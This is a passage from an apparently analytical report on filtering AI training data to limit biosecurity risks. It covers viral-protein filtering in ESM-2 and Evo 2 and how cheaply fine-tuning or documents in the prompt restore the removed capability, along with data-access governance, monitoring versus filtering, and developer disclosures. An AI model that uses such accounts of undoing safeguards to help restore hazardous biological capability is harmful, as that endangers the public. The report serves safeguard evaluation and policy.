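| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The team used two narrower tiers only to sort the test sequences, one for pathogens on government control lists and one for influenza A. At 3 billion parameters, it trained only an unfiltered model and the models with the two broadest filters.

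The models then faced three tasks:

- **Language modelling.** The researchers hid each amino acid in turn and measured the model's loss, also called cross-entropy, in predicting it.
- **Mutation effects.** They compared the model's mutation scores with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.
- **Contacts.** They used the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids touch when the protein folds, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain.

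The next table shows how removing all viral proteins (tier 1) changed the results on viruses.

| Parameters | Cross-entropy | Mutation-effect correlation | Contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | Not stated |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | Not stated |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

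An increase of 0.173 in cross-entropy means the filtered model gave the right amino acid about 16% less probability on average. The changes in mutation-effect correlation were statistically significant only in the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, that correlation changed by less than 0.01 at every model size, and contact precision rose slightly in the largest model. The filter was therefore selective, more clearly so than most language-model filters, probably because taxonomy cleanly separates the forget domain from the retain domain.

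Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Filtering had little effect on small models because they learned little about viruses even without it.

Broader filters raised viral cross-entropy more, though not in proportion to the data they removed. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many sequences as tier 3 but raised viral cross-entropy only 1.6 times as much. Removing relatives as well as viruses helped more in the largest model, where it added another 0.086 to the cross-entropy. More than 80% of the sequences that tier 0 removed were not viral, yet performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed.

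The team stopped training at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. Filtering would probably have a larger effect in a fully trained model, because the gap between the 650-million-parameter versions was still widening when training ended.

### Large losses on HIV, small ones on influenza

The effects of filtering varied widely between virus families. Among families with enough test sequences to measure, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in cross-entropy at 3 billion parameters. It also had the largest drop in mutation-effect correlation.

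| Virus family | Experiments | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae (includes HIV) | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae (includes dengue and Zika) | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae (includes influenza) | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae (phages) | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral experiments | 31 | −0.124 |

The six Retroviridae experiments account for just over half of the total drop. Retroviridae is also the only family for which the researchers can be confident that performance fell, since the Flaviviridae figure is based on three experiments and is statistically compatible with no change. *Expert-guided protein language models enable accurate and blazingly fast fitness prediction* lists six HIV experiments among 28 viral ones from the same benchmark, so the overall drop may largely reflect worse performance on HIV.

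The unfiltered model was much better at predicting Retroviridae than any other family, and families that it predicted well tended to lose more from filtering. Influenza probably changed so little because the unfiltered model had learned little about it. This makes the study less useful to developers worried about pandemics, for whom influenza matters more than HIV. A model that predicted influenza well might lose much more from the same filter, or it might make up for the missing data by generalizing from related proteins. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that larger ESM models narrow the gap between viral and cellular proteins unevenly across virus families, so the outcome could differ by family.

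In the two largest models, filtering also worsened predictions of a virus's fitness, such as how well a mutant grows, more than predictions of protein stability. Stability may depend more on physical rules that a model can learn from any organism's proteins.

### Restoring what the filter removed

To undo the filters, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 434,907 viral sequences for up to 5,000 steps, or 1.3 billion tokens. They counted an ability as recovered when the model matched an unfiltered one of the same size. They estimated the compute as

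compute = (6N + 12Lsd) × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term adds the compute for comparing positions within a sequence, in a model with L layers of width d that processes s tokens at a time. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. The table gives the results for the strictest filter, and the share of tokens was calculated from the published compute figures.

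| Parameters | Language modelling (exaFLOPs) | Same, as share of pretraining tokens | Mutation effects (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 | At most 0.04% | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.08–0.13% | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.29–0.33% | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery took at most 24 exaFLOPs, or about 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which costs $79 at $4 an hour. The language-modelling figures for models of up to 650 million parameters are for phages and unclassified viruses, on which performance recovered slowly. It recovered sooner on human viruses, which would matter more to an attacker. At 650 million parameters, recovery took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs for pathogens on the control lists. Performance on influenza A and the other human viruses had recovered by the first check, after at most 0.6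 exaFLOPs, or about $2 of computing.

Larger models learned more from each step, but they also had more to learn, so they needed more fine-tuning. The researchers report that the fine-tuning needed for language modelling also rose as a share of pretraining tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models need a smaller share. The increase is clear up to 650 million parameters, but the ranges for the two largest models overlap because the researchers tested the largest one at only four points during fine-tuning. The two studies' findings may differ partly because every protein model had the same amount of pretraining. If Rathi and Radford's larger models trained on more text, a fixed amount of fine-tuning would be a smaller share of it.

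Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a model could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the increase in size would have to be enormous. Even if the cost grew with the square of the number of parameters, restoring a 30-billion-parameter model would cost about $8,000.

The protein models did not relearn unusually quickly. The largest needed at least 790 million tokens to recover its language modelling, while the filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted relearning for about 300 million tokens. Recovery took few resources because the protein models were small and the removed sequences were public.

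Recovery was also nearly complete. After 5,000 steps, predictions for a few individual experiments still lagged by up to 0.136 in correlation. But when the team trained the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models further on laboratory measurements, their scores on viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other. Fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, which would matter little to an attacker.

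Fine-tuning the strictly filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins restored some of its lost ability on viral ones. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral experiments, fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind. Still, a biologist who fine-tunes a filtered model for harmless work could accidentally undo part of the filter's effect. Filtered language models, by contrast, gained no hazardous biology knowledge from training on encyclopedia text.

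### Fine-tuning Evo 2

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, ran a similar attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They fine-tuned one copy on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on phage genomes. They then measured perplexity, which would be 4 for a model that gave the four DNA letters equal probability. In a second test, they had the copies predict which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. No copy had trained on that virus.

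| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 viruses | Perplexity on 12 other human viruses | Score on immune escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 | About chance |
| Fine-tuned on phages | 3.73 | 3.73 | About chance |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The immune-escape score is the chance that the model ranks a random escape mutation above a random non-escape one, so guessing gives 0.5. EVEscape, a specialised tool for this task, scored 0.8. The large drop in the first column may mostly reflect memorisation. On the 12 new viruses, the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant. The team also had to cut the length of the passages Evo 2 processes from a million letters to 4,096, which may have damaged the model.

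The experiment suggests that fine-tuning adds some ability, but it can't show what share of the lost ability returned. Measuring that share would require a version of Evo 2 trained with the excluded viruses, and no public version was. Making one would mean repeating a training run on trillions of DNA letters.

Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 as a substitute because its developers had not filtered out viruses. After 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning on viral sequences, Evo 2's correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to ESM-2's. But ESM-2 is a different kind of model and is weak on viruses, so matching it does not require much capability.

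They also got a score of 0.159 without fine-tuning Evo 2, by fitting a simple formula to its internal activity using 5,600 measured mutations. They conclude that the filtered model may already contain knowledge useful for misuse. The same method gave about 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, so much of the 0.159 probably came from the measurements used to fit the formula. They say their results don't show a real-world threat.

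Their most useful finding for data policy is that fine-tuning on some species transfers well to others in the same genus. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on every species in a genus except one. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 chip-hours, it predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Transfer between genera in the same family was much weaker. In the herpes family, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement on the missing genus. Withholding the sequences of a single dangerous species would therefore achieve little if those of its close relatives were public.

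GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data is public. It also warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards.

### Controlling access to the data

If an attacker can undo a filter with public sequences, governments could restrict access to those sequences. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) proposed data use agreements and noted that some databases of infectious-disease sequences already required them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) set out a more detailed scheme with five Biosecurity Data Levels.

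| Level | Data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range and spread to new species, for families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
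| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, for families that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system where they bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. Such environments could also block the export of weights from models trained on the most hazardous data. An independent board would write the classification rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

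The protein results support part of this plan. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models got worse mostly on those families. The models had relied on each family's own data instead of generalizing from other families, so controlling a family's data could keep a model weak on that family without making it worse on the rest. Together with the transfer between species in Evo 2, this suggests setting controls by family or genus.

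However, the scheme covers only newly created data, and the sequences used to restore the capabilities of the ESM-2 and Evo 2 models are already public, so Level 1 controls would not prevent a repeat of those attacks. They might matter for a virus family that nobody has sequenced yet.

The higher levels look more promising because they cover laboratory measurements that are expensive to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume these measurements give models dangerous abilities that sequences alone do not. They acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if models can generalise well enough from them. The gains from non-viral measurements are another reason for doubt, though they closed only part of the gap.

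### Objections from open science

Open databases let researchers check one another's work and combine results from many laboratories, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that governments should be wary of restricting them. They describe how US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on requests. Scientists have complained that some of these decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. However, these protections require staff, and secure computing for large training runs would be expensive, so small laboratories would depend on public funding.

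The scheme may also be broader than its designers intend. They want to restrict only a narrow subset of data, but Level 1 covers every virus that infects a eukaryote, including viruses of crops and insects. Someone studying a tomato virus would face logging and download limits meant to prevent a risk that the virus doesn't pose. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model for studying viruses, judges the model's risk to be low partly because only 0.2% of its training viruses infect humans. A rule limited to human and closely related animal viruses would not restrict most of that work.

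Filtering would also hinder some medical research. Black and colleagues note that making models less capable on viruses may hold back vaccine design, which is most urgent during an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. That exemption might come too late for a new virus, because scientists need to share its first sequences to detect the outbreak.

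As the proposal acknowledges, other countries would have to adopt similar rules. A country that acted alone would slow its own scientists, while an attacker could still download equivalent data from abroad.

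## Deciding whether filtering is worth its costs

Filtering a model's training data involves a trade-off similar to that of restricting pathogen data, which slows honest scientists to hinder a few attackers. Some critics expect capable models to work out whatever a filter removes. Others worry that a filtered model loses knowledge that protects people. A more practical objection is that a company can get most of the benefit from other safeguards at a lower cost.

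### Working out what the filter removed

A reader who replied to O'Brien's forum post about *Deep Ignorance* pointed out that a filter can delete every set of instructions for a bomb, but the model still learns physics and chemistry. A user can then describe what a device should do without naming it. Ordinary text also contains engineering principles and news stories that mention bombs, and a model that reasons well enough could infer the deleted material from them. The reader argued that a developer can't remove this reasoning ability without damaging the model, because the model uses it for everything else.

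A model can more easily reconstruct facts that filtering removed if they follow from principles, such as how to make a chemical or where a program has a flaw, than if they are experimental results, such as which mutation helped a virus spread.

Reasoning can still narrow the search for an experimental fact. Suppose a model can use general biology to reduce a thousand possible mutations to twenty likely ones. A well-equipped laboratory could test all twenty, but a novice could not. Protein models already predict some effects of mutations from sequences alone, so an AI agent that can run such a model might shorten the list further.

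Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact that no single training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances from a place called "City 50337" to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. After about 5,000 examples, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models inferred a coin's bias from individual flips and a function's definition from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 wherever the team compared them, but the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions.

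These experiments made the inference easier than it would be in a filtered corpus. Thousands of examples used the same label and pointed to the same answer, and the model already knew a great deal about Paris. A model trained without weapons research would have to infer something it had never encountered, from text that nobody wrote to hint at it. The experiments also made the inference harder in one way, because the models had to answer without the step-by-step reasoning that current models can do at length. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a later case of the same kind of inference, in which fine-tuned models could describe the behaviour their training examples had taught them.

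*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, with five unlearning methods, questions that required several steps of reasoning often recovered more of the supposedly removed facts than direct questions did. The paper suggests that related knowledge stays intact and supports indirect reasoning. Filtering also leaves related knowledge intact, but an unlearned model may still contain the fact itself, so the result probably overstates how much a filtered model could recover.

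A closer parallel comes from models trained only on old text, since a cut-off date works like a filter that removes every later discovery. Researchers have to train such models from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a current model to act as if it had an earlier cut-off does not reliably remove what it knows. A Chinese newspaper article, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), describes how Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and tried to lead it to quantum mechanics and relativity. He gave it experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and even the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea, but it usually failed and mostly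 imitated the phrasing of old physics texts.

These experiments are hard to interpret because a model that seems to rediscover something may have read about it in later text that leaked into its training data. According to 张, a model that Nick Levine and colleagues trained on pre-1930 text sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents can carry the wrong date, and digitising them can introduce errors. The developers of Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with the same cut-off, avoided modern text-recognition models because, *Time Machine Experiments* explains, these can insert present-day facts into old documents.

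Hla's result is some evidence that removing a field's discoveries leaves a lasting gap. But inventing quantum mechanics is far harder than filling in a missing step of a laboratory procedure, so his model's failure doesn't show that a current model would fail at the easier task.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations when data is scarce, but could plausibly deduce the consequences from premises they are given. He wrote in January. In May, as 张 reports, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a result that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers a genuine conceptual advance. Even if Zahavy is right, an attacker rarely needs a new theory. Planning a synthesis from known reactions is mostly deduction, which Zahavy thinks models could plausibly do.

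The reconstruction objection is therefore strong for chemistry and cybersecurity, and weaker for biology that depends on particular experimental results. Tests of filtered models have mostly used direct questions, which can't measure how well a large model would do if a user led it through a problem step by step and reported laboratory results.

### Learning from fewer examples

A model can also become more dangerous by becoming more sample-efficient, which means it needs fewer examples to learn something. It then learns more from each of the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, so those documents do more harm even if the model is no better at deriving facts from general science.

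The effect on a filter is easy to calculate if we assume that the hazardous documents are spread evenly over a number of techniques:

documents left per technique = (hazardous documents ÷ techniques) × (1 − recall)

Take the invented corpus from the discussion of thresholds, with 100,000 hazardous documents among 100 million, and suppose that they cover 200 techniques.

| Recall | Hazardous documents left per technique | Harmless documents removed |
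|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 999,000 |
| 99% | 5 | 4,995,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 19,980,000 |

As models learn from fewer examples, a developer has to discard more harmless documents to filter out enough of the hazardous ones. If a model needs 30 examples to learn a technique, 95% recall is enough. If it needs only ten, the developer has to raise recall to 99% and lose five times as many harmless documents. If it can learn from one good explanation, even 99.9% recall leaves enough text to teach it up to half of the techniques.

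Greater sample efficiency also helps people who supply the filtered-out text themselves. An attacker would need fewer documents to fine-tune an open-weight model, which matters because good data may cost more than the computing. Someone who puts papers in the prompt would also need fewer of them.

So far this is only a possibility, since filtering has become more effective with size in models of up to a few billion parameters.

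Better models can help make better filters, because a developer can use its current model to label data for the next one. However, Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and they warn that such a gap is harder to find at larger scales. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. It may not need one, because recognising a weapons protocol is probably easier than writing one, but a document that teaches only part of a technique could be harder to spot.

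Sample efficiency may be a more general problem than reconstruction, because it affects experimental facts as much as facts that follow from principles. For now, it is a good reason to test filters on larger models before relying on them.

### Losing knowledge that protects people

A model may need to know that something is dangerous before it can refuse to help with it. If it has never read about a toxin, it might help a customer order its ingredients because nothing about the order looks unusual to the model.

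Research on toxic language gives this worry some support. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind WMDP), found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at telling whether new text was toxic. According to Rathi and Radford, such filtering can also make it harder to teach a model correct refusals. O'Brien and colleagues note that in the paper by Li and colleagues and a similar one, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt, even after safety training. Both papers speculate that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

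O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to habits such as rudeness but not to technical knowledge. Their distinction doesn't settle whether a model without virology knowledge can recognise a dangerous virology question.

Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of their medical models to tell medical words from other words. The classifiers for filtered models did only slightly worse than the one for the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Filtered models therefore still represent the difference between medicine and other subjects, although they know little medicine.

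The refusal training described earlier worked well on the model whose data had placeholders instead of medical words, but badly on the model whose data had whole documents removed. A third model saw the medical words but was not trained to predict them. After refusal training, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions.

This is good evidence that removing a subject doesn't have to make a model uncontrollable, but most published filters for weapons knowledge remove whole documents, the method that did worst in this test. Also, if the best models were simply reacting to unfamiliar words, as Rathi and Radford suspect, an attacker might avoid a refusal by describing a technique in plain language. Rathi and Radford did not test questions worded that way.

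A company that hosts its model can train a separate classifier on the documents it removed and use that classifier to check requests, so the model doesn't have to recognise dangerous ones by itself. The classifier learns to detect hazardous material but can't explain it to users.

The loss to honest experts is harder to avoid, and college biology exams don't measure it. A doctor treating a rare poisoning, a biosecurity officer checking DNA orders and a security engineer testing a patch all need knowledge that an attacker could also use. Anthropic's 2025 filtering study does not settle how far a developer can separate the useful from the harmful in such knowledge.

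Developers can reduce the damage by replacing the removed documents with extra text on general biology, which O'Brien has said made up for most of his models' losses in harmless biology. But extra general biology wouldn't teach a model how to trace the source of an unusual outbreak. Of the two worries about protective knowledge, the one about experts remains, although the one about refusals has a fairly good answer.

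### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained why the company decided not to rely on filtering to prevent chemical and biological misuse. Removing only very specific information had relatively little effect on the models' capabilities. Broader filtering had mixed results, and to work, it would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check conversations, because it can update them quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak.

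Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared the explanation on a forum. O'Brien welcomed it there but asked for the evidence behind it. He asked how much dangerous capability each filter had removed compared with neighbouring knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and whether the tests were exam questions or longer tasks designed by experts. Finally, he asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

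These questions matter because Anthropic reported more encouraging results in a study published in 2025, with a 33% reduction in measured knowledge and no significant loss elsewhere. Both accounts could be true if a filter that lowers a weak model's exam score has much less effect on a capable model that can reason and search. Wei's account is useful testimony from a company with a lot of relevant experience, but without the details, other developers can't tell whether a better filter would have worked.

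Another participant in the discussion generalized the argument against filtering. Even if a filter kept all dangerous knowledge out of the weights and preserved every harmless ability, an agent with web access could still find the dangerous information and reason about it. The company would therefore need monitoring, or a model that declined to use what it found, and if either worked well enough, the company wouldn't need the filter.

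The argument is persuasive for a hosted model with excellent monitoring, but weaker if the monitoring sometimes fails, because filtering makes some of those failures less harmful. O'Brien and colleagues expect that classifiers will always miss some attacks. They also think filtering could help a developer make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A model that stays incapable after many attempts to restore the knowledge provides stronger evidence than one that only refuses.

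### Giving experts access

A company can keep the expertise available but limit who gets it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a restricted database, where the company could log each search and withdraw access immediately. But the model would have to rely on the passages it retrieved, and it might not interpret them as well as a model trained on the whole field.

Rathi and Radford propose offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a fully capable one. Most of filtering's effect comes from the early part of training, so to make the second model, the company could train a copy of the filtered one on the removed material at a reasonable cost. O'Brien made a similar proposal in the forum discussion, arguing that a fairly small group of scientists needs the dual-use knowledge while the misuse risk comes from the general public. He would split the model after mid-training and post-train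 each version separately.

Both arrangements depend on vetting, which could admit a dishonest applicant or reject an honest student or small laboratory without the right credentials. Both arrangements also require the company to control the full version.

| Safeguard | Main weakness | Cost to honest users | Use for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Jailbreaks | Some mistaken refusals | Weak, because fine-tuning removes it |
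| Monitoring by classifiers | Attacks that the classifiers miss | Some blocked requests, less privacy | None once users run the model themselves |
| Filtered model with a restricted database | Mistakes in vetting | Delays, and shallower expertise | Little, because users can supply their own text |
| Filtered public model and full trusted model | Mistakes in vetting, theft of the full model | Delays for experts | Only if the full model stays hosted |
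| Filtering alone | Fine-tuning and text in the prompt | Less expertise for everyone | Some, until someone restores the knowledge |

### The decision for a hosted model

The value of a filter depends on how many attackers get past everything else. A rough estimate is:

share of risk removed = share of attackers who pass the other safeguards × share of the model's dangerous help that the filter removes × share of those attackers who don't restore it

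Suppose a company's monitoring stops 95% of attackers, and a filter would remove half of the dangerous help the model could give. Of the attackers who get through, one in five gets around the filter by supplying the missing text in the prompt. The filter then removes 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2%, of the risk the model would pose without any safeguards. If the monitoring stopped only half of the attackers, the filter would remove 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should measure how many attackers its monitoring stops before deciding how much to filter.

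A 2% reduction could still be worth having if the harm is a pandemic. The company has to compare that benefit with the loss to scientists and with what the same money and effort would achieve elsewhere. Improving the monitoring so that it stops 98% of attackers instead of 95% would remove more risk in this example than the filter does, and would leave the model's knowledge intact.

For most hosted models, the sensible choice is therefore a narrow filter, or none, alongside strong monitoring. The narrow filter would remove detailed weapons protocols and similar documents that few honest users need. Wei's account suggests that its benefit would be small, but its drawbacks should also be small. A broad filter makes sense only if the company also offers vetted experts a full version of the model.

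Filtering is more worthwhile if the company fears that someone will steal the weights, because a thief would run the model where the company can't monitor it. It is also more worthwhile if the company might release the weights later. In that case, the company has to decide about filtering before pretraining, because it can't add an equally effective filter to the finished model.

### The decision for an open-weight model

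For an open-weight model, the first term in the estimate is close to 100%, because users can remove or bypass nearly every other safeguard. Suppose the filter again removes half of the dangerous help, but three in five attackers restore that help by fine-tuning or by supplying documents. The filter then removes 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the risk. That is ten times the reduction for the hosted model with good monitoring, even though more attackers defeat the filter.

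Filtering an open model also affects experts differently. The developer can't offer them a separate version for vetted users, but they can restore the knowledge themselves. Legitimate laboratories may find this easier than attackers because they already have the data and skills. Experts can also use a hosted model. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers and has nobody who can fine-tune a model would lose the most.

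The developer should first estimate whether an unfiltered model would give dangerous help. A small model that knows little virology needs no filter, though the developer may want one as practice for the next model. The decision is harder if an equally capable unfiltered model is already available for download. Attackers will probably use that one, and filtering the new model will protect few people. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will filter. The argument is weakest for the developer of the most capable open model, because its decision determines what attackers can get.

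The value of filtering also depends on the subject, and it is most promising for specialised biology. In chemistry, a developer can remove detailed procedures but shouldn't expect the model to lose its ability to plan reactions. In cybersecurity, Moonshot's removal had a small effect, which suggests that a developer should not base a release decision on filtering.

Finally, before release, the developer should attack the filtered model by fine-tuning it, supplying it with documents, and doing both together, then have experts judge how much dangerous help it gives. If it still gives too much, the developer could use a stricter filter, but that would take another pretraining run, and the new model might fail the same test. Keeping the weights private and offering the model as a hosted service would cost less and let the developer monitor its use.

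## Disclosing and verifying that a model was filtered

AISI has observed that developers sometimes cite filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Regulators, customers and other researchers then have to decide whether to believe them, but published descriptions of the filtering are usually too short for them to judge.

### What developers disclose

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different developer. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety. IBM gave the subject a section for Granite 3.3. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4, while Google and Alibaba wrote one to three sentences for Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The review found nothing for the other four families, which included DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5,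 but the paper notes that a developer may filter without mentioning it. Some of the paragraph-long descriptions mainly concern safety fine-tuning later in training, so fewer than six may describe a pretraining filter.

OpenAI's description of how it filtered the data for gpt-oss is spread across three documents. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes those filters as OpenAI's moderation tool and a set of safety classifiers. The study of worst-case risks adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

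The table compares these descriptions with two others. A dash means that the developer's description of its filtering doesn't include the detail.

| Model | Target | Stage | Method | Amount removed | Test of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Child sexual abuse material, hate, violence, CBRN | Pretraining | Moderation tool and classifiers | — | — |
| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | Pretraining | GPT-4o's CBRN filters, less biology data | About half of several biology datasets; no figure for the filters | Comparison with o4-mini |
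| Beam | Personal data, sexual content | Pretraining | "Automated filtering" | — | — |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | Hazardous biology | Pretraining and annealing | Blocklist | 8.42% and 9.36% of documents | Matched unfiltered model |

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that matched it on general tests but had not had its biology data halved in the same way. The company expected o4-mini to do better in biology. But after training o4-mini not to refuse, OpenAI found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This isn't surprising, because half of a dataset still gives a model plenty to learn from. The comparison tests only the halving, so if the data for both models went through the same CBRN filters, it can't show whether those filters had any effect.

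Anthropic's 2025 study reports scores with and without a CBRN filter, but only for experimental models, so a customer can't use it to determine whether Anthropic filtered the data for any particular Claude model. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without removing the hazardous data, but outsiders can't run the test it used.

In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as an 816-billion-parameter model built for coding and agentic work. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Charlene Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety post-training and judged that it met the company's internal risk thresholds. Both could be true of a model trained on unfiltered data, so neither shows whether Meta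 filtered the pretraining data.

### What "safety filtering" can mean

Developers filter data for many reasons, most of them unrelated to weapons. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) lists the filters used for several earlier models. OpenAI selected text for GPT-3 that resembled high-quality reference collections. The developers of Chinchilla and BLOOM both used quality rules, and they also removed explicit material, with SafeSearch for Chinchilla and a pornography filter for BLOOM. A quality filter could even increase the share of hazardous science in a corpus, because research papers tend to be better written than the average web page.

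The *Beam* report shows how a summary can mislead. Reflection, the model's developer, lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of its safety work. A reader could easily assume this covers weapons, but the filters targeted personal data and sexual content. A developer can avoid this confusion by naming the filtered subjects wherever it mentions the filter.

### Duties and suggestions

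The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models to show that they comply with the Act. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties, but the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

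Requiring developers to describe their training data does not require them to filter it, and a list of sources would be a poor way to check whether they did. Suppose two developers train on the same web crawl, collection of scientific papers and code archive, but only one removes hazardous documents. Their lists of sources would be identical, because the filter removes scattered documents from each source without dropping any source entirely.

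In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warn that it is expensive at scale, makes mistakes and can lower a dataset's quality. They note that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. They make no specific policy recommendations and leave open whether open-weight models should face stricter requirements, such as more testing before release, or be exempt from some reporting.

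Companies also set their own standards. Under Reflection's framework, Beam has a "Limited" rating for biological weapons, meaning it makes no material difference compared with similar open models. A developer can meet that standard without filtering its data if other open models already have the hazardous capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up to a large one.

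### Testing for the missing knowledge

The easiest check for an outsider is to test the model on the subject the developer filtered. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, whatever the developer removed.

Reflection gave 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Its 100 questions cover laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the lowest score was 48.3%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert. So gpt-oss did better than most experts on a subject close to the target of OpenAI's filter. OpenAI may have removed more dangerous material that the test doesn't cover, but its model card is no reason to think that gpt-oss knows little about dangerous pathogens.

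A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may be refusing to answer. On Gryphon Free Response, a written test about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to improve at biology, it scored higher than human experts. An outsider would have been wrong to take the original zero as proof of a successful filter.

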